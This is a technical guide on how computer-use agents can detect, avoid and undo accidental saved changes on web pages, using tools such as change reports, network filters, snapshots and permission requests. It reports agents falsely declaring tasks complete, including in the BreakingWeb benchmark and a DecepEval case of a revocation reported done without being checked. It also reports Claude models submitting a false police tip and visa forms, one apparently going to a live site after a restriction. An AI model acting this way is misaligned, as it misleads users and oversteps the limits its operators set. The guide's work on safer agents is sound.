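A program can avoid much of this guesswork by reading the text description that many applications provide for screen readers. The tools in *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compare this description before and after each action. For a checkbox, the agent receives a line such as "checked=false→true". The tools return "no visible change" if they find no difference, and "unknown" with a reason if they can't tell. They also list any windows that opened or closed.

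The report is much easier to use than two screenshots because it lists each changed field with its old and new values. A change of a single character is as easy to find as a change to the whole page. An agent that explores a form can keep the report's lines as a list of everything it may have to restore.

The tool can only report what an application exposes. Its description may omit custom-drawn controls, as well as rows in a long list that no one has scrolled to yet. In one of the team's runs, the report omitted a value the agent had typed, and the agent had to take a screenshot to confirm that the value was there. A report of "no visible change" is therefore poor evidence that an action had no effect.

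Tools can also omit information that the application provides. Shao and colleagues studied 40 open-source agents and found seven with tools that left out part of the screen state that mattered for the next action. SeeAct, a web agent, couldn't find a table column that was visible only after scrolling sideways, and it concluded that the column didn't exist. Clevrr-Computer always told its model that the screen was 1920 by 1080, whatever the real size. If an agent's action changes a field that the tool doesn't report, comparing the tool's output from before and after the action won't reveal the change.

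Even a perfect report describes only the state of the screen. "checked=false→true" means that the box now has a tick in it, but the page may not have stored the change. In their agent's instructions, Wang and colleagues warn that "Accepted input is not evidence", and tell the agent to reload the page after a change on the web and to read a setting again after changing it. These are good rules for changes the user requested. But Wang and colleagues also tell the agent to stop once it has evidence for each requirement of the task, so it has no reason to check anything else, such as a weekly summary that it turned on by accident.

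### What network requests can show

A web page has to send something to a server to change the data there. The program that runs an agent can often record this traffic, and the first thing to check is each request's method, a word at the start that indicates the type of operation requested.

RFC 9110, the HTTP standard, divides request methods into safe and unsafe. GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE are safe, meaning they are intended only to read data. POST, PUT and DELETE are unsafe, as is PATCH, which a separate standard defines. If a page sends a POST request containing "weekly_summary: true" just after the agent flips the switch, the page has almost certainly tried to save the new setting.

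"Safe" describes what a method is meant to do, and a developer can ignore that intention. An ordinary link sends a GET request, but the server can respond by deleting a record. RFC 9110 warns developers about this and gives an address ending in "page?do=delete" as an example.

In May 2005, Google released the Web Accelerator, a free program that made browsing faster by fetching the pages behind links before anyone clicked them. Following a link is supposed to only read data, but some web applications, including 37signals' online organiser Backpack, used ordinary links for commands such as "delete". The accelerator followed these links and deleted people's data. Some of the links opened an "Are you sure?" dialog when a person clicked them, but the accelerator's automatic fetching did not trigger it.

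An agent that opens every link on a page to see where it leads can do the same damage. It should read a link's label and address first, and be careful with links in emails, because opening one often confirms or cancels something immediately. Seeing only GET requests also doesn't prove that nothing changed.

Other kinds of traffic make the method less useful:

- **Visitor statistics.** Many pages send a POST request whenever someone clicks, scrolls or leaves, in order to count visits. These requests store something, but they don't change the user's data.
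- **GraphQL.** Pages that use this query language usually send reads and writes as POST requests to the same address. The body of the request normally shows whether it is a "query", which reads, or a "mutation", which writes. Some pages send only a short code for a query that the server already knows, so even the body may not help.
- **WebSockets.** A page can open one lasting connection with a GET request and then send messages through it, none of which has a method. A shared editor may use the same connection for edits and cursor movements.
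- **Offline queues.** An agent that watches the network for five seconds sees nothing if the program is holding the change until it reconnects.

The status code in the server's reply also doesn't always show whether data has changed. Status 200 means the request succeeded, but a GraphQL server may return it with an error message in the body. Status 202 means the server has accepted the request but hasn't finished processing it.

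### How much a write request should change the agent's mind

Because of all this traffic, seeing a write request is less informative than it seems. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 30% chance that a page saves by itself. Suppose also that 95% of pages that save send a visible write request after a click, and that 40% of pages that don't save send one anyway, mostly for visitor statistics. These are invented numbers. If the agent sees a write request, the probability that the page saves becomes

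0.30 × 0.95 / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.285 / 0.565 ≈ 50%.

Seeing a write request moves the agent from fairly doubtful that data has changed to unsure. If it sees no write request, the probability of a change falls to 0.015 / 0.435, or about 3%. So in this example, seeing no request is more useful evidence than seeing one. That depends on the 95% chance of seeing a request when data has changed, which would be much lower for programs with offline queues.

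Reading the request's contents helps a lot. Suppose 90% of pages that save send a request containing the changed field and its new value, and only 3% of pages that don't save do. Seeing such a request then raises the probability that the page saves from 30% to about 93%.

Re-reading the stored value removes most of the remaining doubt about whether an action changed it. Suppose a re-read returns the new value on 98% of pages that save and on 1% of those that don't. An agent that thought there was a 50% chance the page had saved would raise that to about 99% if it found the new value, and lower it to about 2% if it found the old one.

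### Version histories and activity logs

Many programs keep a version history, which shows earlier states of a document, or an activity log, which lists who changed what and when. If the agent flipped a switch at 14:02 and the log has an entry such as "Weekly summary turned on, 14:02" under the user's name, that is strong evidence that the action changed stored data.

An agent can also use a log to find changes that re-reading misses. If the agent flips the switch on and off again, the stored value is the same as before, but the log may contain two entries. This matters because the first flip may already have sent emails.

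Not every change leaves a log entry, though. Programs often record edits to documents but not changes to personal settings, or show the log only to administrators. A version history may combine several minutes of edits into one version, so a test word that was typed and then deleted may not appear at all. Entries can also arrive late. Before relying on a log, an agent should find an older entry for the same kind of change, which at least shows that the program records it.

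An agent usually works in the user's account, so the log may not distinguish its changes from the user's own. Changes made by automations can also appear under the user's name. Comparing the exact times in the log with the agent's own record of what it clicked helps identify which changes it made. While reading a history, the agent should avoid clicking "Restore", which is often beside each version and makes a new change.

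### Re-reading in a fresh session

An agent can check whether an action has changed stored data by loading the data from the system again and comparing it with the record from before the action. This is most reliable in a fresh session, which is a new sign-in that shares nothing with the page the agent has been using, such as one in a private browser window or on another computer. If the program offers an interface for other software, the agent can also read the value through that.

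Reloading the same page is quicker but less conclusive. Some forms keep an unfinished draft in the browser and restore it after a reload. In the earlier shop example, an agent that typed 1 over a price of 49.00 could reload the page and still see 1, even though the server had kept 49.00. A fresh session wouldn't contain the draft.

Reloading the page, or just switching to another window, can also trigger the save that the agent is trying to detect, so the agent should first restore any text it doesn't want to keep. A separate browser running elsewhere avoids the problem because opening it doesn't affect the first page.

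The agent also has to wait long enough before re-reading the data. If a form saves after a half-second delay, a re-read at 0.3 seconds still shows the old value, 49.00, and the agent wrongly concludes that its action changed nothing. Saves on a timer take longer, and an offline queue can hold a change for hours. Re-reading once after a few seconds and again after closing the original page will catch most delayed saves. If the program works offline, the agent should also check that the program has finished synchronising.

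The agent may also be looking at an old copy of a page, because browsers and services such as Cloudflare keep copies to save time. A shop's public page may still show a price of 49.00 for several minutes after the stored price has changed to 1.00. The editing page is usually more up to date. But to check what customers can see, the agent has to open the public page without signing in, because a new session in the user's account may show a draft that nobody else can open.

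Colleagues may have changed the data in the meantime. With a record of the old price, the agent can usually work out what happened after it typed 1:

| Price on re-reading | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 49.00 | The page hasn't saved the 1, or somebody has already changed it back |
| 1.00 | The page saved the 1 |
| 52.00 | A colleague or an automation changed the price |
| Empty or 0.00 | The program rejected or converted the value, or saved the field while it was empty |

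A price of 52.00 doesn't prove that the 1 was never saved, because a colleague may have noticed the strange price and corrected it. Switches are even harder to check because they have only two positions. If the agent flips a switch and a colleague flips it back, the value matches the record, and only a log can show that it changed.

Re-reading the stored setting also can't show what else the change caused. If the summary switch sent fourteen emails, the setting won't record them. An agent that finds a save should check for such effects separately, for example in the list of sent messages or the history of automations.

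Re-reading stored data takes time, and signing in again to do so may send the user a security warning. The check is worthwhile after the agent has touched a control that might save by itself, and before it reports that it changed nothing, but it isn't needed after every scroll. Once a re-read has shown that a particular switch saves immediately, the agent can assume that it does for the rest of the task.

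### When the page reports a save that never happened

The best evidence on whether agents check stored data comes from BreakingWeb, a test introduced in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026). It uses copies of seven kinds of website, including an email service, a shop, a hotel-booking site and a patient portal.

BreakingWeb has 519 pairs of tasks. In each pair, an agent does the same task once on the normal site and once on an altered version. The alteration may be a near-identical decoy record, a temporary error, an outdated response or a misleading message. The researchers selected alterations that a competent user could detect and work around.

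A scoring program compares the site's data before and after the run, rather than relying on the agent's claim to have finished. It checks that the agent made every change the task required and didn't change protected data. If the task is to mark five invoice emails as read, the agent fails if it marks only four, or if it marks all five and one other message.

The most relevant alteration is the forged success response. When the agent presses a button, the test intercepts the page's request before it reaches the part of the server that would store the change, and returns status 200, which the page treats as success. In some tasks, the test also makes the page display "Saved." Nothing has changed on the server. After one or more of these false replies, requests work normally again, so an agent that re-reads the data and retries can still finish the task.

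In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to the shop. It submitted the return, received a forged reply, and declared the task finished at its fifth step without looking at the order. It passed the same task on the normal site.

The team tested six agents that read a text version of the page, using a larger and a smaller model from each of three companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and its mini version, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The alterations reduced their success rates by 18 to 28 percentage points, or 23 on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, though its success rate fell from 72% to 45%. Forged replies occurred in 504 of the 3,114 runs on altered sites, and 70% of those 504 runs failed.

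People coped better than the agents. In a smaller set of 140 tasks, their success rate fell from 76% to 66% on the first attempt, and from 81% to 75% when they repeated each task immediately. The second-attempt comparison is slightly biased in people's favor, because the agents started every run with no memory of an earlier one.

Yin and colleagues also classified how the agents failed. Among the six text-based agents:

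| Kind of failure | Share of classified failures |
|---|---|
| The agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing | 75% |
| The agent made the required changes but normally also altered protected data | 18% |
| The agent got stuck, for example by repeating an action | 7% |

The team calls failures in the top row "belief failures". Between 54% and 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the agent, so on these sites an agent's report that it had finished was very weak evidence that it had succeeded. These failure rates would be lower on ordinary websites, because the researchers had altered every site in this part of the test.

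Forged replies explain only part of the 75%, since they were present in only 17% of the failed runs. In many other runs, the agent may have chosen a decoy or forgotten one of several changes. The classification is also rough. It uses words such as "saved" or "done" in the agent's last written reasoning to decide whether a success message misled the agent, but the agent could write "done" without having seen any message.

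Silent failures do seem unusually hard, though. In a group of tasks where a silent failure was the only alteration, success fell by 51.5 percentage points, compared with 4.8 in a group with only decoys. The researchers didn't assign tasks to these groups at random, so some of the difference may come from the tasks themselves.

Three other agents saw only screenshots. Getting stuck caused 57% of their failures, and two of the three often repeated the same action at least five times. Five clicks on a switch that saves automatically would store five changes and leave the setting reversed.

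### What BreakingWeb implies for unnoticed saves

BreakingWeb mostly measures cases in which an agent meant to change something and wrongly believed that it had. It gives no rate for unnoticed accidental saves, such as when an agent explores a settings page and wrongly believes that it has changed nothing.

Re-reading the stored data is the remedy for both mistakes, but BreakingWeb suggests that agents don't do this reliably. Its prompt told them to verify that the task was complete before reporting, yet many stopped too early. An agent that thinks it has only been looking has even less reason to check, so it would probably miss many accidental saves, although nobody has shown this with BreakingWeb.

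The 18% of failures that involved protected data are more relevant here. In these runs, the agent did everything the task required but usually changed something else too, and declared the run finished without repairing it. The true share of failures with unwanted changes may be higher, because runs that also missed a required change were counted in the 75%. Many of the unwanted changes probably came from the agent choosing the wrong record and deliberately editing it, and the figures don't separate these from changes that a control saved without the agent realising.

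Unwanted changes made up 26% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures, 5% of Sonnet 4.6's and less than 1% of each screenshot-only agent's. The screenshot-only agents rarely completed all the required changes, so they had few chances to fail in this way, and their low rates don't necessarily mean they were more careful.

Since a general instruction to verify wasn't enough, the program around the model should do some of the checking. It can record the relevant values before the agent starts, read them again in a separate session at the end, and give the agent a list of every difference, which the agent has to explain before it reports to the user. Because ordinary code makes the comparison, the check doesn't depend on the agent suspecting that it has changed something.

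## Trying things out without changing the real thing

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models on real websites. One is submitting a sensitive form when the model should not have. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and did not name the organisations, but the Philadelphia police and a US State Department official have described two such cases.

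In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On July 18 the model came to a police site about unsolved murders, wrote in the tip form that it might have information about a case, and submitted it. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Sending a tip is an explicit commit, so the model could have avoided it by stopping before it submitted the form.

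The visa forms are harder to classify. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, quote a State Department official's account that a model under test submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May through the department's public form. The department processed none of them. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, reports, citing the New York Times, that the applications were incomplete, but also describes them as filed. The Times sentence quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) mentions only that the agents "filled out" applications. An incomplete application could be a draft that the form saved automatically, but none of these accounts describes a draft, so the model probably submitted the applications.

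The model had probably been told not to submit the visa forms. Fortune reports that, in a case separate from the police tip, a model submitted forms on an undisclosed government site "instead of stopping before submission". This description fits the visa case, although Anthropic didn't name the site. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, adds that the model was supposed to complete a practice version of a form, and that it went to the live site after the practice page failed to load or the model closed it. Cross gives no source for this, but it matches what Anthropic calls "persistence", where Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

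Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests. An agent working for a user sometimes has to use the live site, but it can often learn what it needs without changing the user's data there. The methods below are ordered roughly from least to most preparation.

### Reading and looking

An agent can read the documentation without changing any data. A help page may list the two menus that appear under the "Weekly summary for everyone" switch, but it may describe an older version or a more expensive plan, so the agent should tell the user where its answer came from.

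An agent that can read the page's code may also find the summary's days and levels of detail there while the switch is off, because some pages load every menu at the start and hide the ones that don't apply yet. Other pages build the menus only after someone flips the switch, so menus missing from the code may still exist.

Just viewing data can have effects too. Opening an unread email normally marks it as read, and some programs tell people who has viewed their document or profile. In a shared inbox, colleagues may use the unread mark to find requests that nobody has started on. An agent that opens forty messages to see what kinds of request come in could make all forty seem to be taken.

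### A read-only account

When the agent uses a read-only account, the server refuses changes that the account isn't allowed to make. This protects the data even if the agent misreads a switch or clicks in the wrong place, and nobody has to work out how each control saves.

The main drawback of using an account that can't change settings is that the agent may not see what it needs. Many programs hide settings pages from such accounts or grey out the switches, so the agent can't reach the two menus under the summary switch. Someone with permission to create accounts also has to set up the restricted one.

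A "read-only" account can usually still edit its own profile and notification settings, and in some programs it can post comments. Greyed-out controls don't always prevent changes either, because the server may still accept a change that the page blocks. Whoever sets up the account can check this by trying to edit a record that doesn't matter through every route the agent will have.

### Duplicates, test accounts and previews

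A duplicate lets the agent try every control, including those a read-only account can't open. But copying an object often also copies its connections to the real world.

| What the agent copies | What may stay connected | What a trial could do |
|---|---|---|
| A newsletter | The list of recipients | Send a test issue to every subscriber |
| A calendar event | The guests | Send everyone a second invitation |
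| A spreadsheet | Scripts that contain the address of the original file | Write test values into the original |
| A customer record | The customer's email address, and rules that run on new records | Send the customer a second welcome message |
| A shop's website | The account details for its payment company | Charge a real card |

If the agent duplicates the team's project to try the summary switch there, and the copy has the same fourteen members, flipping the switch can email all of them about a project they don't know. Removing them from the copy first might send each of them a message about losing access. Creating an empty project with the user as its only member would be safer, although it may lack options that depend on the real project's settings.

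Before trying anything in a duplicate, the agent should check the duplicate's members, recipients, automations and connected accounts. Creating the duplicate is itself a change, because it may appear in colleagues' file lists or start a rule that runs on every new record. If the user asked the agent only to look, the agent should mention the copy and offer to delete it.

A test account keeps trial changes out of the user's own records, but other people may not know that it is a test. If the agent orders a lamp through a test account on a live shop, someone in the warehouse may pack the lamp. The best test environments also replace the services they connect to with simulated versions. For example, Stripe, which processes card payments, has a test mode where made-up card numbers work and no money moves.

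Previews are useful for checking appearance, such as how a longer product name would fit on the page. But edits in some previews can change real data. Developers may give a new version of a website its own address while connecting it to the live site's database. If an agent edits a price in that preview, customers of the real shop see the new price.

An agent can also accidentally leave the practice environment. If Cross is right about the visa forms, the model had a safe copy to work on but could still reach the real one. An operator can prevent this by blocking the live site's address in the agent's browser, and should tell the agent to stop and report the problem if the copy fails to load. Putting "TEST" in the copy's name also helps, because browser tabs that look the same are easy to confuse.

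### Blocking what the page sends

The program that runs the agent's browser can let a page load normally, then block any request that would change data on the server. The simplest filter allows GET requests, which are meant only to read data, and blocks POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE.

This could work very well on the notification page. When the agent flips the summary switch, the two menus appear, and the filter blocks the request that would have saved the change. The agent can then read the menus without anyone getting an email.

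From then on, though, the screen and the server disagree, and what the agent sees depends on how the developers wrote the page:

| How the page is written | What the agent sees after a blocked flip | What it might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| It updates the screen without waiting for the server | The switch is on, perhaps with a "Saved" message | The weekly summary is now on for everyone |
| It puts the switch back after a failed save | The switch goes on, then off again | The click missed, so it should try again |
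| It fetches the menus from the server after saving | The switch is on, with no menus | The summary has no options |

The stored setting is off in all three cases. Later screens can be wrong too. A form may need a record number from the server before it shows its second page, so the agent may never reach that page. A total may also include a price that exists only in the browser.

The agent's instructions should therefore include a warning that the filter is on, and that the page can still show how the interface works but no longer reliably shows what the user's data contains. Without that warning, an agent could report that it had changed a setting when it hadn't.

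It is safer for the filter to refuse a request openly than to send back a false success message, unless the program also labels every false reply for the agent. A false success message lets the agent explore further, because the page carries on as if it had saved, but it is the same kind of forged reply that misled agents in BreakingWeb.

A filter based on request type also wrongly blocks many searches and sign-ins, because pages often send them as POST requests. It misses edits sent over a shared editor's open connection, as well as delete links.

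The riskiest moment may come after the agent has finished, because some pages keep a change that failed to send and try again later. If the program removes the filter while the notification page is still open, the page may send the blocked change and turn on the summary. The program should close the browser session and delete everything the page stored in it before removing the filter. Re-reading the setting in a fresh session then shows whether anything got through.

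### Snapshots and branches

A snapshot is a saved copy of a working environment that the agent can return to later. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes snapshots of an agent's own environment and also tries to reverse changes the agent has made elsewhere.

Planarian keeps the agent's files and running programs in a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer. The agent's requests to an outside service go through a proxy, an intermediary program that records how to reverse each one. To take a snapshot, Planarian waits for unfinished requests to complete, freezes the sandbox, and saves the files and the programs' memory. It also records how far the agent has got in the list of outside requests, then lets the sandbox continue.

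To return to an earlier state, the proxy undoes earlier requests, most recent first, by sending new requests called compensating actions. Planarian then restores the files and programs in the sandbox. If it restored only the sandbox, and the agent had updated a database and written a report about it, the report would revert but the database would keep the new data.

The prototype can reverse changes to databases that use SQL, a common database language. Suppose an agent changes a price from 49.00 to 1.00 and later from 1.00 to 2.00. For each change, the proxy copies the row's old values, makes the change, and records which row it affected, all in a single transaction, so the database can't store the change without the information needed to undo it. The proxy undoes the newest change first, restoring 1.00 and then 49.00, because the opposite order would leave the price at 1.00.

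Planarian keeps the model's record of what it tried. After restoring an earlier state, it gives the model a description of that state and of what happened after it last time. This suits exploration because the agent can undo a change without losing what it learned.

Planarian adds little to the time a task takes. In a test with 50 database tasks, it took a snapshot after each request and rolled back both the sandbox and the database, which added 3% to the total time. In nine system-administration tasks without a remote database, snapshots and rollback added 1%, compared with 20% for a method that copied everything each time. Planarian is faster because it saves only what has changed since the last snapshot, and it does much of this while the agent is waiting for the model's reply.

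Guo and colleagues also report that Planarian improved task quality by up to 15 times, but that figure comes from the video game Mario, where the agent could return to an earlier point after dying. Its scores in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft were only 1.4 times as high as without Planarian. Taking snapshots without being able to return to them also raised scores somewhat, perhaps because it changed the games' timing, so rollback doesn't account for all of the improvement. These results are decent evidence that an agent can use a second chance, but weak evidence of how well it would explore a settings page.

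Planarian can also fork a snapshot, which means starting a separate sandbox from it. An agent could use this to import a customer list with two different settings, compare the results and keep the better one. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) proposes making such branches a basic operating system service. Each branch changes only its own version of the files. The first branch to commit applies its changes to the original and invalidates the others. For programs that save automatically, committing works like a Save button, since a document editor can write to disk every few seconds inside a branch without changing the original file until the branch commits.

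### Where snapshots stop working

If a remote service offers no snapshots, it can't be rolled back from the agent's side. A system like Planarian can only send another request that reverses the first, if the service allows it. Planarian rejects requests that it can't make reversible, so they never reach the service. This keeps the data safe, but it also prevents the agent from trying those actions.

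Two sandboxes can safely change remote data at the same time only if the service holding that data can branch it, as the databases Neon and Dolt can. Otherwise, Planarian stops the forked sandbox from using the proxy.

The prototype's proxy handles database commands, not clicks in a web browser. Suppose an operator takes a snapshot with the notification page open, the agent turns on the summary switch, and the operator restores the snapshot. The browser may then show the switch as off, because its old memory has been restored, while the setting is still on at the server. Restoring the snapshot would then have hidden the change without undoing it. After any snapshot is restored, the agent should reload the pages it had open before relying on them.

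Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the data the agent is using. If a coworker corrects the test price of 1.00 to 52.00 before the rollback, restoring the old row would replace the correction with the old price of 49.00. A compensating action also can't recall an email that the first change triggered.

An organisation that runs its own software can avoid much of this by copying the whole server, turning off the copy's outgoing email and letting the agent experiment there. If someone else runs the online service, the user usually has to rely on the earlier methods or give the agent permission to make a real change.

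### Asking before the first edit

Developers commonly have an agent ask for permission just before a final step. OpenAI trained Operator, the browser agent it launched in January 2025, to ask before completing significant actions such as placing an order or sending an email. Anthropic advises developers to have a person confirm decisions with meaningful real-world consequences and steps that need consent, such as accepting cookies or terms of service. Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model, released in October 2025, can mark an action as needing the user's confirmation. Magentic-UI, a research prototype Microsoft released in May 2025, asks before actions that may be irreversible.

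If a form has a Submit button, the agent can fill in everything and then ask the user once, before submitting, whether to save it. That is too late to ask on a page that saves by itself. If the agent flips the summary switch, reads the menus and then asks "Shall I save these settings?", the page has already saved the change, so the user can't prevent it by answering no.

Rules that sort actions by type can miss edits that save automatically. Osaurus, an AI app for the Mac, classes typing as a change that the user can review or undo. That is fair for a window with Apply and Cancel buttons, but in the earlier example of the shop's product form, a customer could have bought the product at the test price before the user reviewed anything. A permission system therefore has to class the same keystroke differently depending on how the page saves. If it doesn't know how the page saves, it should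 treat the first edit as the final step.

An agent that asks earlier will also ask more often, because it often won't know whether a control saves by itself. It can take less of the user's time by asking about several controls together. Suppose it wants to try ten switches, each with a 10% chance of saving immediately and causing five minutes of trouble. The expected harm from each is half a minute, so a question that takes the user one minute isn't worthwhile for any single switch. The expected harm from all ten is five minutes, so one question about the whole group is worth a minute of the user's time.

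Asking too often also makes each question less useful, because someone who has approved thirty harmless requests in a row will probably approve the next without reading it. Agents should therefore start with safe methods, such as reading or using a test project, and ask only about what remains. A user can also give permission in advance for a limited area, for example by letting the agent change anything in a project called "Agent test" but requiring it to ask before the first edit anywhere else.

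The permission should cover only what the user could foresee. If the user lets the agent flip the summary switch and a second switch labelled "Include clients" appears underneath, the agent needs to ask again before flipping it.

### Wording the request

"May I continue exploring the notification settings?" is a poor request. Most users would agree to it, because exploring sounds harmless and nothing in the question suggests that fourteen people might get an email. A better one would be:

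> To see the options under "Weekly summary for everyone", I would have to turn it on. The page has no Save button, so the change will probably take effect at once. All 14 team members may get an email. I could turn the summary off again, but I couldn't take back the email. May I turn it on briefly, or should I look for the options in an empty test project, which would email only you? I'll leave the switch alone until you answer.

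In this version, the agent explains why it expects the change to take effect at once, so a user who knows the program can correct a wrong assumption. It tells the user that it can restore the setting but can't take back the emails. It also offers a safer way to get the same answer, which many users would choose.

The last sentence matters if the user is away. An agent that takes silence as a yes, or looks for another way to turn on the switch, would show the persistence that Anthropic described. If the user agrees to the change, the agent should record the current settings before making it.

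## Undoing an accidental change and reporting it

In the earlier shop example, an agent typed 1 over a price of 49.00. Suppose a fresh session shows that the form saved the 1. The agent should restore the price quickly, but the methods that look fastest often fail.

Clicking Cancel doesn't undo the change, because the form has already saved it. At most it closes the window, which the agent may mistake for a successful undo. Reloading the page shows the stored value, 1.00, and can erase the undo history, which many web editors keep only in the open page's memory. Clearing the field is another edit, and leaves the product with no price.

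### The repair, step by step

1. Stop exploring. Leave the original page open so that its undo history survives.
2. Record what the system stores now, and the time. Read it in a second session, not by reloading the first.
3. Find the earlier value in the agent's notes, an early screenshot or the version history.
4. Choose the narrowest way back, meaning one that restores this value and changes as little else as possible.
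5. Restore the value.
6. Re-read it in a fresh session, along with the values around it.
7. Tell the user, even if the repair worked.

Step 2 is easy to skip, but without it the agent may overwrite a colleague's correction.

Agents also skip step 6. In a case from *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of agent deception, an agent had to revoke a login credential but couldn't reach the system that held it. The agent recognised that it didn't know the credential's status, then reported the revocation as complete. The test conditions encouraged deception, so the case doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

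### Four ways back

| Way back | When it works well | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Undo command | The agent has just made the edit and the page is still open | It often doesn't cover settings, and it may remove a colleague's later change |
| Version history | The agent doesn't know the old value, or changed a lot of text | Restoring a whole version removes everyone's later work |
| Retyping the old value | The agent changed one field or switch and recorded its earlier value | The screen may not have shown everything the field contained |
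| Asking an administrator | The user's account can't reverse the change | It takes longer, and a restored backup may also remove later work |

Retyping the old value is usually best for a single setting. In a spreadsheet, though, a cell that displays 49.00 may contain a formula that adds a margin to the supplier's price. If the agent types 49.00, the cell looks right until the supplier's price changes. The agent should restore the formula instead.

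A repair can also cause new effects. Flipping a switch back may send a second round of emails, and restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can be even riskier. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering, a restored agent may word its requests slightly differently the second time. An outside service then treats them as new requests, so the agent can send a payment twice. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any rollback mechanism.

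### Undo when several people are editing

When one person edits alone, the undo command reverses the last change. In a shared document, undo could be local, reversing the last change by the person who presses it, or global, reversing the last change by anyone. *Just Undo It* (2024), a study of undo in shared virtual reality, credits this distinction to Abowd and Dix. It also describes Prakash and Knister's proposal for selective undo, which lets people undo changes to particular objects only.

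*Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers* (Stewen and Kleppmann, 2024) tested how undo works in six products when two people change the same thing, such as a spreadsheet cell or the colour of a rectangle. Google Sheets, Google Slides, Excel Online, PowerPoint Online and Figma all used local undo. Miro, an online whiteboard, blocked undo once another person had changed the same item.

In the shop example, suppose the price was 49.00, the agent changed it to 1.00, and a colleague corrected it to 52.00. If the agent now presses Undo, the result depends on the rule:

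| Rule | Price after the agent presses Undo |
|---|---|
| Local undo | 49.00 |
| Global undo | 1.00 |
| Undo blocked | 52.00 |

Global undo removes the colleague's correction and brings back the agent's mistake. Local undo restores the price from before the agent's edit, but it also removes the colleague's later correction. Blocking undo is safest here, although it would be a nuisance if the colleague had only fixed the currency symbol.

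Stewen and Kleppmann still prefer local undo, and they are probably right for people. Under global undo, someone who presses Undo may reverse a colleague's work on another page without seeing anything happen. An agent can avoid this by re-reading the value before it presses Undo. If the value is no longer the one it typed, it should not use Undo.

If the agent has already pressed Undo, pressing Redo normally brings back the colleague's 52.00. It must do this before typing anything, because most programs clear the redo list after a new edit. In the algorithm that Stewen and Kleppmann propose, each copy of a document has its own undo list, so a user on another computer couldn't undo the agent's edit with Ctrl+Z, even with the same account.

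An accidental change is harder to undo once a colleague has built on it. Suppose an agent adds a test column to a customer list, and a colleague takes it for a real one and enters thirty phone numbers. Removing the column would also remove the numbers. *Baseline* (Edwards and Petricek, 2025) describes an experimental system for tracking changes to data that treats this kind of relation as a dependency. For example, adding an item to a list depends on the step that created the list. Most programs won't warn an agent about such dependencies, so before undoing a change, it should look for later changes in the same place and ask the people who made them.

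### Restoring a whole version

Restoring an earlier version of a shared document can undo an agent's mistake, but it also removes any edits that other people have made since that version. Suppose the agent deletes a paragraph at 14:02 and notices at 14:30, while three colleagues have been writing elsewhere in the document. Restoring the 14:00 version brings back the paragraph but removes everything the colleagues wrote in those 30 minutes. Many programs keep the newer version in the history, so the colleagues can recover their text if they notice that it is gone.

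The agent should open the old version, copy the missing paragraph and paste it into the current version. Some programs also let users restore only part of their work. In Google Sites, a website builder, a user can restore one page without restoring the whole site, according to Google's *Find what's changed in a site*.

Google's *Find what's changed in a file* describes an edit history for each spreadsheet cell, where an agent can look for an old price. The history may leave out changes to a cell's format, changes made by formulas, and added or deleted rows and columns. It may also leave out everything before someone restored a past version, so an agent that restores a whole spreadsheet can hide the record it would need to explain the accident. Google also warns that it sometimes merges revisions, so the exact version from before the mistake may not exist.

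### A sharing switch that was on for 40 seconds

Suppose a user asks an agent what sharing options a file called "Salaries 2027" has. Four people can open the file. The agent turns on a switch labelled "Anyone in the company can view", reads the options that appear, and turns the switch off again.

| Time | What happens | Stored setting |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:05 | The agent turns the switch on | On |
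| 10:14:08 | The program emails 200 employees a link to the file | On |
| 10:14:31 | One of them opens the file and downloads a copy | On |
| 10:14:45 | The agent turns the switch off | Off |

The setting now reads the same as it did at 10:14:04, but the log has two new entries, 200 people have an email about a salary file, and one of them has the salaries.

Forty seconds can be long enough for someone to open the link. If each of the 200 people has a 1% chance of doing so in that time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

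After turning the switch off, the agent should check:

- who has access now, by name, because the company-wide setting may have replaced the original list of four people
- whether the link in the email still works for someone outside that list
- which emails, chat messages and app notifications the program sent
- who viewed, downloaded or duplicated the file during the 40 seconds
- whether any automation ran because someone had shared the file

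Some of these checks will be inconclusive. Many programs record changes to sharing but not every view, so a log that lists no downloads is only weak evidence that nobody has a copy.

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from a simulated office. An agent had posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company-wide chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. It deleted the message, then checked in both the chat program and the spreadsheet that only the accounting team still had access. It then shared the file in the right channel and told those involved about the error. Checking both programs mattered because deleting a message doesn't necessarily withdraw access to the file it links to.

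### How well agents find their way back

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether five agents could return to an earlier state after a wrong step. They used simulated Linux and Windows desktops and began with tasks each agent had already completed. They replayed each successful run three times and kept it only if it succeeded every time, which made a later failure less likely to be due to chance.

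For each test, the team replayed a run up to a chosen point and had the same model deliberately make mistakes, usually for one step in the short tests and for up to five in the long ones. They kept the cases where the task then counted as failed. The agent either continued with its original instructions or received a screenshot of the earlier state and an explicit instruction to return to it.

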